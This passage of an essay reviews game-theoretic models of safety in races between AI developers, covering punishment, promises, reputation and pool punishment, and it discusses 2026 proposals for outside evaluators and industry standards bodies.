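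What developers would actually do is a different question. Han and colleagues model a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever earns more, and ask whether SAFE would displace UNSAFE more easily than the reverse. In a large population, the strategy with the advantage is the one that earns more when half the developers use each. SAFE has the advantage if

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

which is 0.78 here. The two thresholds divide races into three zones:

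| Zone | Disaster risk | Better for the developers | What they end up doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Below 0.33 | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
| Dilemma | 0.33 to 0.78 | SAFE | UNSAFE |
| Compliance | Above 0.78 | SAFE | SAFE |

Han and colleagues conclude that a short race needs regulation only in the dilemma zone. This zone grows with the number of developers, because one UNSAFE developer is enough to beat all the SAFE ones. With *N* developers, its upper limit is 1 − 1/(*sN*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*)), or 0.94 for five developers.

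"Better" here means better for the developers. Han and colleagues call the racers' average payoff social welfare, but their model doesn't include the public. A race with a 30% risk of disaster falls in the innovation zone, where they think regulation could do harm. People outside the race who would suffer from the disaster could reasonably disagree.

Companies also seem more likely than imitators to choose SAFE in part of the dilemma zone. At a risk of 0.7, an UNSAFE developer facing a SAFE one expects about 46 a round, less than the 51 it would get by being SAFE too. It would therefore choose SAFE if it could be sure its rival would do the same. Imitators drift towards UNSAFE anyway, because a SAFE developer does so badly against an UNSAFE one. At risks between about 0.67 and 0.78, two companies that plan ahead and can check on each other might need only reassurance. Below that range, each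 would want to be UNSAFE even if it trusted the other completely.

### When the threat of copying is enough

Direct reciprocity needs no special sanction, because each developer stops being careful when its rival does. Han and colleagues include a conditional strategy that plays SAFE in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. Whether this strategy helps depends on how long the race lasts.

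A race is short, in their sense, when the prize per round (*B*/*W*) is much larger than the market benefit. With a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 rounds is short and one of a million rounds is long. Their formulas give these thresholds when nobody detects UNSAFE play:

| | Short race | Long race |
|---|---|---|
| All-SAFE is better for the developers above | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Unconditional SAFE has the advantage above | 0.78 | 0.64 |
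| Conditional SAFE has the advantage above | 0.78 | 0.25 |

In the short race, copying an UNSAFE developer hardly affects it. The UNSAFE developer gains half a step on its rival in the first round, and the rival then matches its speed but never catches up. By copying, the rival earns about 2 a round instead of 0.6, but it has still lost a prize worth 50. The UNSAFE developer still expects about 61.

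In the long race the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, so the developers care mostly about the market. An UNSAFE developer can exploit a conditional developer for only one round in a million. After that neither takes precautions, and the head start is worth almost nothing.

The long-race threshold of 0.25 is probably too low, though. A conditional developer facing an UNSAFE one is UNSAFE for nearly the whole race, but the payoff formula assigns it no risk of disaster. If it ran the same risk as its rival, the threshold would be 0.50. Copying would still help, since 0.50 is lower than the 0.64 for unconditional SAFE.

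This also affects one of the paper's more surprising recommendations. Han and colleagues find that developers in long races may be too careful, and recommend that policy then encourage risk-taking. With no detection, this applies between 0.25 and 0.50, where conditional developers stay SAFE even though they would all earn more by being UNSAFE. If these developers ran the full risk, that range would disappear.

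Detection also matters a great deal in a long race, but in a short one, losing a round's market benefit is trivial next to the prize. Han and colleagues also consider a harsher version in which a developer, once detected, loses its market benefit in every later round. This comes closest to a lasting bad reputation, but it still doesn't change the result in a short race. By the same logic, exclusion from joint research would deter few developers in a short race unless it also reduced their chance of winning.

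It is hard to say which race real developers are in. If being first brings lasting control of a market, the race is short in this sense. If later entrants can learn from the leader and catch up, as Askell and colleagues think possible, the prize for being first is smaller and reciprocity is more likely to work.

People seem to copy unsafe rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people played a two-player race with the same per-round payoffs. The race lasted nine rounds on average, the winner received 100 units, and only a winner or a tied player could have a disaster. When the race was level, participants who had just played SAFE had about 1.8 times the odds of playing UNSAFE next if their rival had just played UNSAFE. Participants also tended to play UNSAFE more often when they fell behind.

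These results came from exploratory analysis. The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk of disaster was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The copying is still worrying because one unsafe move can set off others. A threat to copy works only if the rival expects it and holds back; otherwise, copying adds a second unsafe developer.

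### Slowing a rival down

Since copying fails in a short race, Han and colleagues study punishment that affects speed. Their punisher always plays SAFE. When its rival plays UNSAFE, the punisher slows the rival from the next round on, which also slows the punisher. A developer might do this by refusing to collaborate with the rival or by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or the media.

The outcome depends on how much speed each side loses. Here are three versions of a 100-step race between a SAFE developer and an UNSAFE one:

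| Speed lost by the SAFE developer | Speed lost by the UNSAFE developer | New speeds | Winner | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 and 1.5 | UNSAFE | About 67 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 and 0.75 | UNSAFE | About 132 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 and 0.5 | SAFE | About 142 |

When both lose 0.75, the punisher barely moves and still loses the race. But the UNSAFE developer takes twice as long to win, so the prize is worth about 76 a round to it instead of 150. Punishers then gain the advantage over UNSAFE developers at a risk of about 0.67 instead of 0.78. If each side loses at least 1.5, neither can finish, and punishers have the advantage throughout the dilemma zone.

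Han and colleagues contrast this with ordinary social dilemmas, where punishment promotes cooperation only if it harms the target much more than the punisher. In a race, even very inefficient punishment can help. But this result depends on measuring success by the average payoff per round. A company that expected to win the same prize a year later might not mind the delay so much, particularly if the punisher had fallen further behind.

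In the last row of the table, by contrast, the punisher gives up 0.3 of its speed, the UNSAFE developer loses 1, and the punisher wins the prize of 10,000. Punishing is then no sacrifice, because it is how the punisher wins. In the dilemma zone, punishment that slows the punisher a little and the UNSAFE developer a lot greatly reduces UNSAFE play.

Punishment also makes the model's developers careful in the innovation zone, where they would all earn more by taking risks. This happens when punishment harms its target a lot and the punisher only a little, because punishers then win races whether the risk of disaster is high or low. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, since the developers would be better off without the punishment.

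The punishers in the model slow down only rivals that really were UNSAFE. In practice, a developer that could win by slowing a rival would also have a reason to accuse careful ones. Han and colleagues acknowledge that developers may interfere with competitors for bad reasons, for example through cyber-attacks, but they leave this out of the model.

Second-order free riders, who are SAFE but don't punish, appear here too. Nothing drives them out while everyone is SAFE, and if they become common by chance, UNSAFE developers can return. In the dilemma zone, the population therefore cycles between punishers, SAFE non-punishers and UNSAFE developers.

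Developers can also reward each other. Han and colleagues model a SAFE developer that gives up some of its own speed to speed up other SAFE developers, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. If giving a reward lowers the giver's speed by 0.3 and raises the recipient's by 1, rewarders have the advantage over UNSAFE developers once the risk exceeds about 0.62. But SAFE developers that accept rewards without giving any do better than those that give them. Rewarders are therefore always rare, although they help SAFE play to spread.

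Rewards don't cause over-regulation in the innovation zone. In the dilemma zone, punishment reduces UNSAFE play at least as well as rewards do, except when rewards are a heavy burden on the giver but very effective. Han and colleagues therefore suggest rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and sanctions when the risk is clearly high.

Joint research that is open only to developers that test would both reward those developers and sanction the rest. In the mutual aid game, a developer that accepts help and gives none loses its good standing. The rewarders in the race model need this kind of sanction, but Han and colleagues leave reputation for future work.

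### Punishing only broken promises

Punishment that depends on the level of risk would avoid over-regulation, but someone would have to know the risk while the technology was still new. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) suggest instead letting developers choose whether they can be punished.

Before the race, each of two developers says whether it is willing to promise to be SAFE. The promise takes effect only if both are willing. A developer that declines may be UNSAFE without punishment, but one that promises and then plays UNSAFE can lose speed. There are five strategies:

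| Name in the model | Offers to promise? | What it does | Punishes a broken promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | SAFE if the rival also promises, otherwise UNSAFE | No |
| AS-out | No | Always SAFE | No |
| AU-in | Yes | Always UNSAFE | No |
| AU-out | No | Always UNSAFE | No |
| PS | Yes | SAFE if the rival also promises, otherwise UNSAFE | Yes |

AS-in is a second-order free rider, AU-in is a cheat, and AU-out is what Han and colleagues call "honest" about being unsafe.

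The earlier payoffs show why this works. At a disaster risk of 0.6, two developers that promise and keep their word get 51 a round each, before the cost of making the agreement. A developer that declines to promise gets no head start, because PS and AS-in respond by being UNSAFE from the first round, and each side then expects only 30.8. At a risk of 0.2, two UNSAFE developers expect 61.6 each, so declining is the better choice. Developers therefore choose the right behaviour for the level of risk without anyone setting a rule in advance.

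A developer also loses little by being the first to offer a promise. If its rival declines, both are UNSAFE and the developer earns as much as everyone else, minus any cost of making the offer. Being the first to promise is much easier than being the first to shun others in a group that already shares research.

Punishment is still necessary to deal with cheats. At a risk of 0.6, a developer that promises and then plays UNSAFE against AS-in expects a payoff of 61, while AS-in gets 0.6. PS punishes the cheat by slowing it down.

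Han and colleagues compare efficient punishment, where the punisher loses 0.3 of speed and the cheat loses 1, with inefficient punishment, where each loses 1. Without promises, efficient punishment causes over-regulation in much of the innovation zone, and inefficient punishment leaves a lot of UNSAFE play in the dilemma zone. With promises, honest risk-taking prevails when the risk is low, PS prevails in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and AS-out prevails when the risk is high. Some cheats survive if punishment is inefficient.

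In another version of the model, an outside institution, such as the European Union or the United Nations, slows down offenders, so no developer loses speed by punishing. The results are similar. Promises reduce UNSAFE play in the dilemma zone and prevent over-regulation in the innovation zone. Without promises, the institution over-regulates too. If it takes away 0.5 of an offender's speed instead of 1, it over-regulates less but also does less good in the dilemma zone.

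This comparison doesn't settle who should do the punishing, because the institution's work is free in the model. Han and colleagues leave minimising the institution's costs to later research. They find that an institution could take over the punishing without changing which developers promise and which decline, if somebody else paid for it.

The public might not like how the agreement treats developers that refuse to sign. Careful developers stop taking precautions when they face a rival that won't promise to do the same, so each refusal results in two unsafe developers. Applied literally to the Paris call, this would mean that signatories drop their precautions when competing with a company that hasn't signed. Han and colleagues report in a footnote that safety levels are similar when developers willing to promise stay SAFE whether or not their rival promises, which would be a more acceptable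 arrangement.

The model also covers only promises between two developers, while the White House accord has six signatories. A group promise might take effect only when every member signs, which would give each member a veto, or when most members sign, in which case the signatories would have to decide how to treat the others. Han and colleagues leave commitments between more than two developers to future work.

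### Letting reputation do the work

Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a cheat's public reputation could serve as the punishment. *Words are not Wind* (Krellner and Han, 2025) builds a model around this idea, with no fines, loss of speed or enforcer.

A population of 100 players meets in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player first decides whether to offer a joint commitment to cooperate, which Krellner and Han also call an arrangement. The arrangement is public and takes effect only if both players offer it. The two players then cooperate or defect. If they had an arrangement, everyone else forms a good opinion of a player who cooperated and a bad opinion of one who defected. If they had none, nobody's opinion changes.

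The most successful strategy is to make arrangements only with players one trusts, cooperate within them and defect otherwise. If cooperation costs 1 and is worth 5.5 to the partner, and an arrangement costs each side 1, the payoffs from one meeting are:

| | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Each of two players that keep an arrangement | 3.5 |
| A player that breaks one | 4.5 |
| Its victim | −2 |
| Each player if there is no arrangement | 0 |

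A player that breaks an arrangement makes a one-time gain of 1. Almost everyone then distrusts it, and it forgoes 3.5 each time a trustworthy partner turns it down. The partner avoids a loss of 2 by refusing, so refusing is in the partner's own interest, as it is in the mutual aid game.

The new feature of Krellner and Han's model is that refusing a partner can't damage the refuser's reputation. In the mutual aid game, observers who disagree about a defector also disagree about whoever refuses it. Krellner and Han's observers need to know only whether there was an arrangement and whether each side kept it, not what anyone thinks of the partner. They judge independently and sometimes mistake cooperation for defection, but these mistakes don't spread from the defector's reputation to the refuser's.

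Cooperation evolves in nearly all simulations where its benefit exceeds the combined cost of cooperating and making the arrangement. In the standard setting, where observers are wrong 1% of the time, players cooperate more than 70% of the time in almost all of these cases. Cooperation is less common when mistakes are frequent, but it never disappears.

Cooperation isn't perfectly stable. When most players are trustworthy, players that make arrangements with anyone do slightly better than careful players that check their partners, because they never turn away an honest partner by mistake. Once these trusting players are common, cheats can exploit them. Careful players then recover, because cheats can't exploit them for long. Very large benefits make the problem worse by encouraging more trusting players, and cooperation falls somewhat.

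Developers could make a pact to share joint research in which each side promises to run the agreed tests. Krellner and Han think their approach applies to promises of help in a future emergency, such as defensive alliances between states, provided nobody yet knows who will need the help. A pact to share incident reports has the same form. Leading developers that rarely expect to need help would have less reason to sign.

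The approach works less well for the tests themselves. The pact's members can withhold only the research, so a developer that refuses to sign still benefits from its rivals' tests.

Krellner and Han assume that everyone observes every interaction and always knows whether there was an agreement beforehand. Developers usually announce their agreements, so the assumption about agreements fits them fairly well. But much testing takes place in private, where other developers can't observe it. A developer could therefore sign an agreement to run safety tests, skip them and keep its good reputation.

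A group of five would also be unforgiving. If each of a developer's four rivals misjudges 5% of what it sees, a single broken promise would turn all four against the developer about 81% of the time. Nobody would then make another arrangement with it, so it could never recover its reputation. Krellner and Han recognise this problem and suggest that observers might give credit for cooperation outside arrangements. A developer could then win back trust by running the tests for a while without belonging to the pact.

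### What the models leave out

The three race papers don't model reputation, and Krellner and Han's paper doesn't model a race, so none of the four shows whether a good reputation would be valuable enough to restrain a developer close to winning a very large prize. The race papers also represent the loss of joint research only as a loss of speed, and they don't estimate how much speed a real developer would lose by refusing a partner or being refused.

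*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises the wider literature for concentrating on winner-takes-all arms races. The review cites joint safety benchmarks and shared attempts to find flaws in models as examples of cooperation between developers. If several developers can profit at the same time, as they do now, the prize for winning matters less and the results for long races become more relevant.

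The market in the race models has a fixed size. With a total benefit of 4 per round, five SAFE developers would each get 0.8 and pay 1 for precautions, so all of them would lose money until one won the race. Safety has no effect on demand unless others detect an UNSAFE developer, and an accident at one developer doesn't make customers distrust the rest.

Han and colleagues mention other gaps in the model. Setbacks from unsafe work might lengthen the race, and so might a loss of public trust. Artificial general intelligence is the prize in a single race in the model, but it might require solutions from several. The strategies are also crude. A real company can run some tests and skip others, or become careless only when it falls behind. Companies also differ in speed, money and exposure to lawsuits.

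Researchers have begun to use language models as players to study more complicated races. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in races with two to five players. Some models could recall the rules but failed to keep track of the race or calculate expected payoffs, and describing the same game differently could change their choices. Adding players had no consistent effect across models. Pham and colleagues warn that their results apply only to the models and prompts they tested, so we can't yet use these simulations to predict how five companies would behave.

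## The view that an outside body must watch and punish

Developers that enforce their own agreement have to find out who skipped a test and then punish a company they may want as a partner. An outside body could do both. It could inspect records that a developer would not show a rival, and it could apply a penalty without waiting for a developer to act first.

An outside body can watch developers without punishing them, supplying reputations and leaving customers, rivals or courts to act on them. To punish developers, the body must impose the loss itself, which takes money and authority as well as information. Nearly everything developers adopted in 2026 provides only for watching, whereas much of the formal argument for an outside body is about punishing.

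### Paying for an enforcer in advance

Under pool punishment, members pay in advance for a common enforcer, much as taxpayers pay for the police. Suppose each of the five developers can pay 1 into a fund before anyone knows who will test, and each payment adds 3 to the fine for every offender. An offender pays one fine, however many rules it broke. If the other four developers test and pay, the fifth gets:

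| Fifth developer's choice | If the fund fines only skipped tests | If the fund also fines non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Test and pay | 4 | 4 |
| Test without paying | 5 | −7 |
| Skip the tests without paying | −2 | −2 |

When the fund fines only skipped tests, a developer does best by testing without paying. If all five do this, the fund is empty and skipping is worth 10 again. The free-rider problem is slightly worse with a fund than when developers punish each other directly, because a non-payer saves 1 every round, even if nobody has skipped a test.

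Fining non-payers removes this temptation. Developers that punish each other directly could likewise punish those that refuse to punish, but they would struggle to identify them. While everyone is testing, a developer that would refuse looks the same as one that is ready to punish. A fund collects its money before every round, so non-payers can be identified at once. Pool punishment can therefore survive long periods of good behaviour, during which developers' willingness to punish each other directly might fade unnoticed.

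In exchange for this stability, each of the five developers earns 4 instead of 5, even if nobody ever breaks a rule. The fund is also hard to start. If all the others test but only one of them pays, the fifth developer gets 7 by skipping the tests and 4 by testing and paying. Testing and paying is clearly better for it only once three of the others pay.

Karl Sigmund and colleagues modelled the choice between direct and pool punishment in 2010. Their players can contribute to a group project, free-ride, punish in either way, or stay out of the project for a small, safe income. Pool punishment spreads only if players who don't pay into the punishment pool are fined too. It then displaces direct punishment, but the average payoff falls.

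*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) tested these predictions on 100 people in groups of five. In each round, a player could take €0.40 and stay out, or join the project and choose whether to contribute €0.50. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.1 and divided them among everyone who had joined.

Eight of the twenty groups could use both kinds of punishment in the main game. Before seeing who had contributed, a player could pay €0.50 toward a "police". Each such payment took €1 from every offender. After seeing the contributions, a player could pay €0.50 to take €1 from an offender, and could do this for each offender. For the first 10 of the 25 rounds, only non-contributors counted as offenders. After that, so did players who contributed but didn't punish.

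At first, players made little use of either kind of punishment. Once non-punishers faced fines, players used the police more and almost stopped punishing directly. Most of the group paid for the police in an average of 87.5% of the last ten rounds.

When the police were the only means of punishment and players who didn't pay for them were fined, players averaged about €0.51 a round, not much more than they could get by staying out. If everyone had contributed and nobody had punished, each would have made €1.05. Traulsen and colleagues note that the groups would have done better to abandon the police and punish each other directly. But players kept paying because anyone who stopped alone would have faced fines from everyone who still paid.

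The experiment is good evidence that pool punishment can last but weaker evidence that it is necessary, since most players contributed even before non-punishers faced fines. The experimenters also made pool punishment expensive to see whether players would choose stability over higher payoffs. A shared auditor might cost large companies proportionally much less.

The bigger difficulty for developers is that the experimenters enforced the fines. A voluntary fund can't fine a company that never joined unless someone gives it power over non-members. Governments are the obvious candidates to do that, but Henrich and Boyd's objection to relying on a state applies here too.

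Researchers have looked for ways to make a punishment fund easier to start and maintain. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017), in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, reasoned that a fund should first punish those who don't pay into it, because this is more likely to raise enough money to punish other free riders. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, address the fact that pool punishment rarely emerges in very large populations. They propose a matching fund that first rewards members for cooperating and for supporting the enforcer, and disappears once pool punishment has taken over. Developers might copy this by offering early members a benefit, such as shared testing facilities, before introducing any fines.

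### When journalists do the watching

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* models an industry with no punisher. Developers ("creators" in the paper) choose whether to make a safe product at extra cost, and users choose whether to adopt the product. A developer earns 0.4 when a user adopts its product, whether or not it is safe. The user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one.

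Some users always adopt and some never do. Others follow free media whose verdicts are no more accurate than chance, or pay for good media that investigate developers and are right 90% of the time in the main examples. Developers and users tend to copy more successful members of their own group.

Good media make safety profitable because 90% of their followers adopt a safe product and only 10% adopt an unsafe one. If all users follow good media, this difference is worth 0.32 to a developer. Safety is therefore profitable once about 31% of users follow good media if it costs 0.1, or about 63% if it costs 0.2.

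Users also have to find the information worth buying. If it costs 0.1, the payoffs imply the following:

| Share of developers that are safe | Best choice for a user |
|---|---|
| Below 41% | Adopt nothing |
| 41% to 82% | Pay for good media |
| Above 82% | Adopt everything |

Good media therefore reduce demand for their own reporting. When most developers are safe, users stop paying for information and adopt every product, which lets unsafe developers back in and gives users a reason to pay again. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* finds these cycles, and safe development survives them but never becomes permanent.

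At the other extreme, the industry can get stuck with no safe products and no users. If too few developers are safe, users adopt nothing, and developers gain no benefit from being safe. Of about 1.2 million starting points, 38.6% led to this outcome. In one example, starting with half the developers safe produced lasting cycles, but starting with 45% led to collapse. Smaller simulated populations whose members sometimes changed strategy at random repeatedly escaped this state.

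Cooperation depends on both the cost and the quality of information. With the other parameters at their usual values, it breaks down when good media cost users more than about 0.35 or when safety costs developers more than about 0.25. Expensive investigations also have to be more accurate to be worthwhile.

The model fits faulty products better than it fits skipped safety tests. In the model, users suffer directly if they choose badly, whereas the agreed tests mostly protect other people. A customer who reads that a developer skipped a test for biological weapons risks may be disturbed but keep using the product, which works as well as before.

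### Why a regulator might not bother

Unlike journalists, regulators can punish developers, but they must also be willing to do so. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) treats regulators as players with their own interests. They receive funding when users adopt AI, and spend money on writing rules, monitoring developers and punishing offenders.

In the basic version, the regulator is funded whether or not it does any of this, so it is always better off doing nothing, however large a penalty it could impose on developers. Developers then have no reason to be safe.

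One remedy is for the government to reward regulators that catch unsafe developers. This produces another cycle. Once developers are safe, regulators have nobody left to catch, so they stop enforcing the rules and unsafe development returns. If unsafe products are very harmful, users may never adopt AI, which leaves regulators with nothing to do.

The other remedy is for users to trust AI only when the regulator has a good record. A regulator that doesn't enforce the rules then loses its funding. In one set of examples, this funding is worth 4 and enforcement costs 0.5, so when developers are safe, the regulator gains by enforcing if more than an eighth of users are willing to trust AI on these terms. Alalawi and colleagues find that this can lead to effective regulation, safe development and full trust, as long as regulation is cheap enough.

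This remedy assumes that users know how well each regulator has done its job, but most people don't know how thoroughly an auditor checked a model. An outside body therefore needs a reputation too, and someone has to be able to judge it.

### How a skipped test comes to light

Outsiders currently learn about a developer's tests mainly from the developer. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). If a report doesn't mention a test, the developer may never have run it, or may have left it out because it disliked the result.

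Other information comes out through accidents, journalists and former employees. In 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI's contracts stopped departing staff from criticising the company, and OpenAI removed the clauses after the coverage. Such clauses block one of the few ways to learn that a developer skipped a test. An accident may also reveal a skipped test, but only after the harm that the test might have prevented.

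In September 2026, Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. They would have roughly the same access as employees and would check whether a developer keeps its safety commitments. They would also report incidents and assess both the training process and the finished model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. For instance, they could compare a company's published list of tests with its internal records of the tests staff ran.

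Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may talk to them much as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

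METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. An intermediate group of evaluators will receive more information than SecureBio and won't need approval to publish.

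This is probably the best way yet to find out whether a developer ran its tests, but it covers only one developer and has few evaluators. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. They can deter a developer from skipping tests without reading everything, as long as the developer can't predict what they will read. But a small team may well miss a badly run test, which is harder to spot than a skipped one.

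### Who learns the result

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that oversees American securities brokers. Brokers fund it through fees, and it can fine or bar them from the industry, so it is a real example of pool punishment. US law also requires most brokers to belong to it, which gives it a power that a voluntary club lacks.

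*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Copying FINRA's tests would be much easier than copying its penalties, because developers could set up the tests themselves but would need a government's help to bar a company that refused testing from the market.

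The White House accord has the outside auditor report to a narrower audience, an independent committee of the developer's own board, which must make sure that the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president described the approach as corporate "self-policing".

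The three arrangements differ as follows:

| Arrangement | Who observes | Who learns the result | What happens to a developer that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six evaluators inside the company | The public, if METR publishes | No fixed penalty |
| Hassabis's standards body | An industry body that tests models before release | Still under discussion in September 2026 | Still under discussion in September 2026 |
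| White House accord | An auditor or evaluator that the company hires | A committee of the company's board | The committee must see that the company fixes the problem |

A published finding could make exclusion from joint research work much better. In the earlier example, skipping a test saves a developer 5, and joint research over twenty rounds is worth about 14.5. If the others exclude every defector they discover, the threat deters skipping once the chance of discovery is just over a third. With only ten rounds, the chance has to be more than two thirds. METR could supply such findings without punishing anyone.

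If an auditor reports only to a developer's board, rivals can't use its findings to decide whom to exclude, so the developer could fail its audit and keep its good standing with them. The audit may still improve safety, since directors can act on problems that executives would rather ignore.

A body that fines offenders directly doesn't depend on other developers' willingness to act. If skipping a test saved a developer 5 and the body had a one-in-three chance of discovering it, the fine would need to be above 15 to outweigh the saving. A ban on releasing an untested model might be simpler, because the developer would lose the advantage it hoped to gain by skipping the test.

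### A watcher without a penalty

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find problems but can't by themselves change a company's behaviour. She thinks they also need agreed measurements, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a requirement that companies fix the problems. Rubio-Licht goes further and argues that a developer that fails should have to make its model safe or not release it.

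The blogger thezvi raises a similar worry about risk reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Independent audits would help, thezvi argues, but a developer that wanted to game a report could probably satisfy the wording of almost any rule. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps another that it takes more seriously.

One reply is that exposure is itself a punishment. If Amodei is right that good safety practices attract staff, and sometimes customers, a bad report from METR would do a developer some damage even without a fine. This argument is more convincing for a company like Anthropic, which markets itself partly on safety, than for one whose customers and staff mainly want the most capable model.

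The other reply is that voluntary arrangements can become law. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require leading developers to have embedded evaluators. In November, Amodei called for legislation covering risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new rules, which would let courts impose penalties that evaluators can't.

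The accord's text also allows for its measures to become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The US government's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, is due to report on risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027. Its findings may show whether the government wants to go beyond self-policing, but the president's public opposition to AI guardrails suggests it won't go far beyond that.

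### Evaluators who need to be let in

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which worries experts interviewed for CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Both companies had also sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. An evaluator that depends on a company for access may hesitate to embarrass it, particularly if the company could choose a more accommodating evaluator instead.

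The same problem appears in the laboratory design in *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game* (Ozono, Jin and colleagues, 2016), where one leader punishes group members with money that the members choose to provide. A leader who punishes the members who provide the most may have less to spend next time.

Anthropic's terms with METR address part of this objection. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company says its evaluators must not own shares in it or depend on it financially or operationally. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Anthropic also can't suppress a bad finding, though the right to publish is a weaker safeguard if Anthropic can choose not to renew the arrangement.

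The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers go further by allowing private interviews with their staff, letting evaluators publish promptly, and disclosing any limits on access, including any areas closed to evaluators. thezvi wrote in December that letting evaluators in was useful, but that companies had not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly because protecting intellectual property makes it expensive and awkward.

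Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The important difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners. A legal requirement such as the FRONTIER Act would make evaluators harder to dismiss, especially if someone other than the developer chose and paid them.

Legal backing would create a different danger, because the largest developers could shape the rules. If three companies design the standards body, they might choose tests that they already pass and that a smaller rival can't afford, or drop a test that has become inconvenient for all three. The accord carries a similar risk, since the companies it covers meet to write the standards their auditors will use.

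Developers have to be involved because they know the most about how their models work and fail. Independent members of the outside body could outvote them on the standards, and publishing the tests would let outsiders see which ones were easy. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, which would make it harder for a few large companies to weaken every rule at once. His support carries some weight because he runs one of those companies, but it leaves open who would write the minimum.

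## The view that shared risk, not punishment, decides

On the view that shared risk decides, developers hold back when an unsafe system is likely enough to cause a disaster that would end every developer's business, and race when it isn't, whatever their reputations. The developer that built the system would lose its business too, so it has a reason to run safety tests even if no one would punish it for skipping them. The case for exclusion, fines and audits, by contrast, rests on the assumption that a developer gains by skipping tests unless others penalize it.

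Some leaders of AI developers describe the choice in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh quote both men and ask why coordination is so hard.

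### Two developers and a safety threshold

In the race models of Han and colleagues, a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a disaster that ruins two developers at once, whichever is ahead.

Each developer chooses how fast to advance, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change its speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both developers are at or below the threshold. Once either passes it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk may grow as the leading developer gets further above the threshold.

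The model does not explicitly include safety tests, but running the agreed tests roughly corresponds to waiting for safety to catch up before advancing, and skipping them roughly corresponds to advancing without waiting.

Until a disaster, a developer with capability *A* and a rival with capability *A*′ earns profit at the rate exp(α*A* − β*A*′). Fudenberg and Koh use these values in one of their illustrations:

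| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| α | How strongly a developer's own progress raises its profit | 2 |
| β | How strongly its rival's progress lowers its profit | 1 |
| *g* | Speed of safety progress | 0.5 |
| *r* | Rate at which developers discount later profits | 3 |

The length of a unit of time is arbitrary. If one unit is ten years, developers discount later profits at 30% a year, and two developers that race side by side see their profits grow by about 10% a year.

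Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. Under racing, both developers always go at full speed. Under pacing, two developers that are level at the threshold advance at speed *g* and face no risk. If one is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader decides when to stop and wait for it. If they are level but slightly above the threshold, both pause until safety catches up.

Both patterns depend only on how advanced the developers and safety are now, not on anyone's past behavior, so standing plays no part in them.

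### When racing is worth the risk

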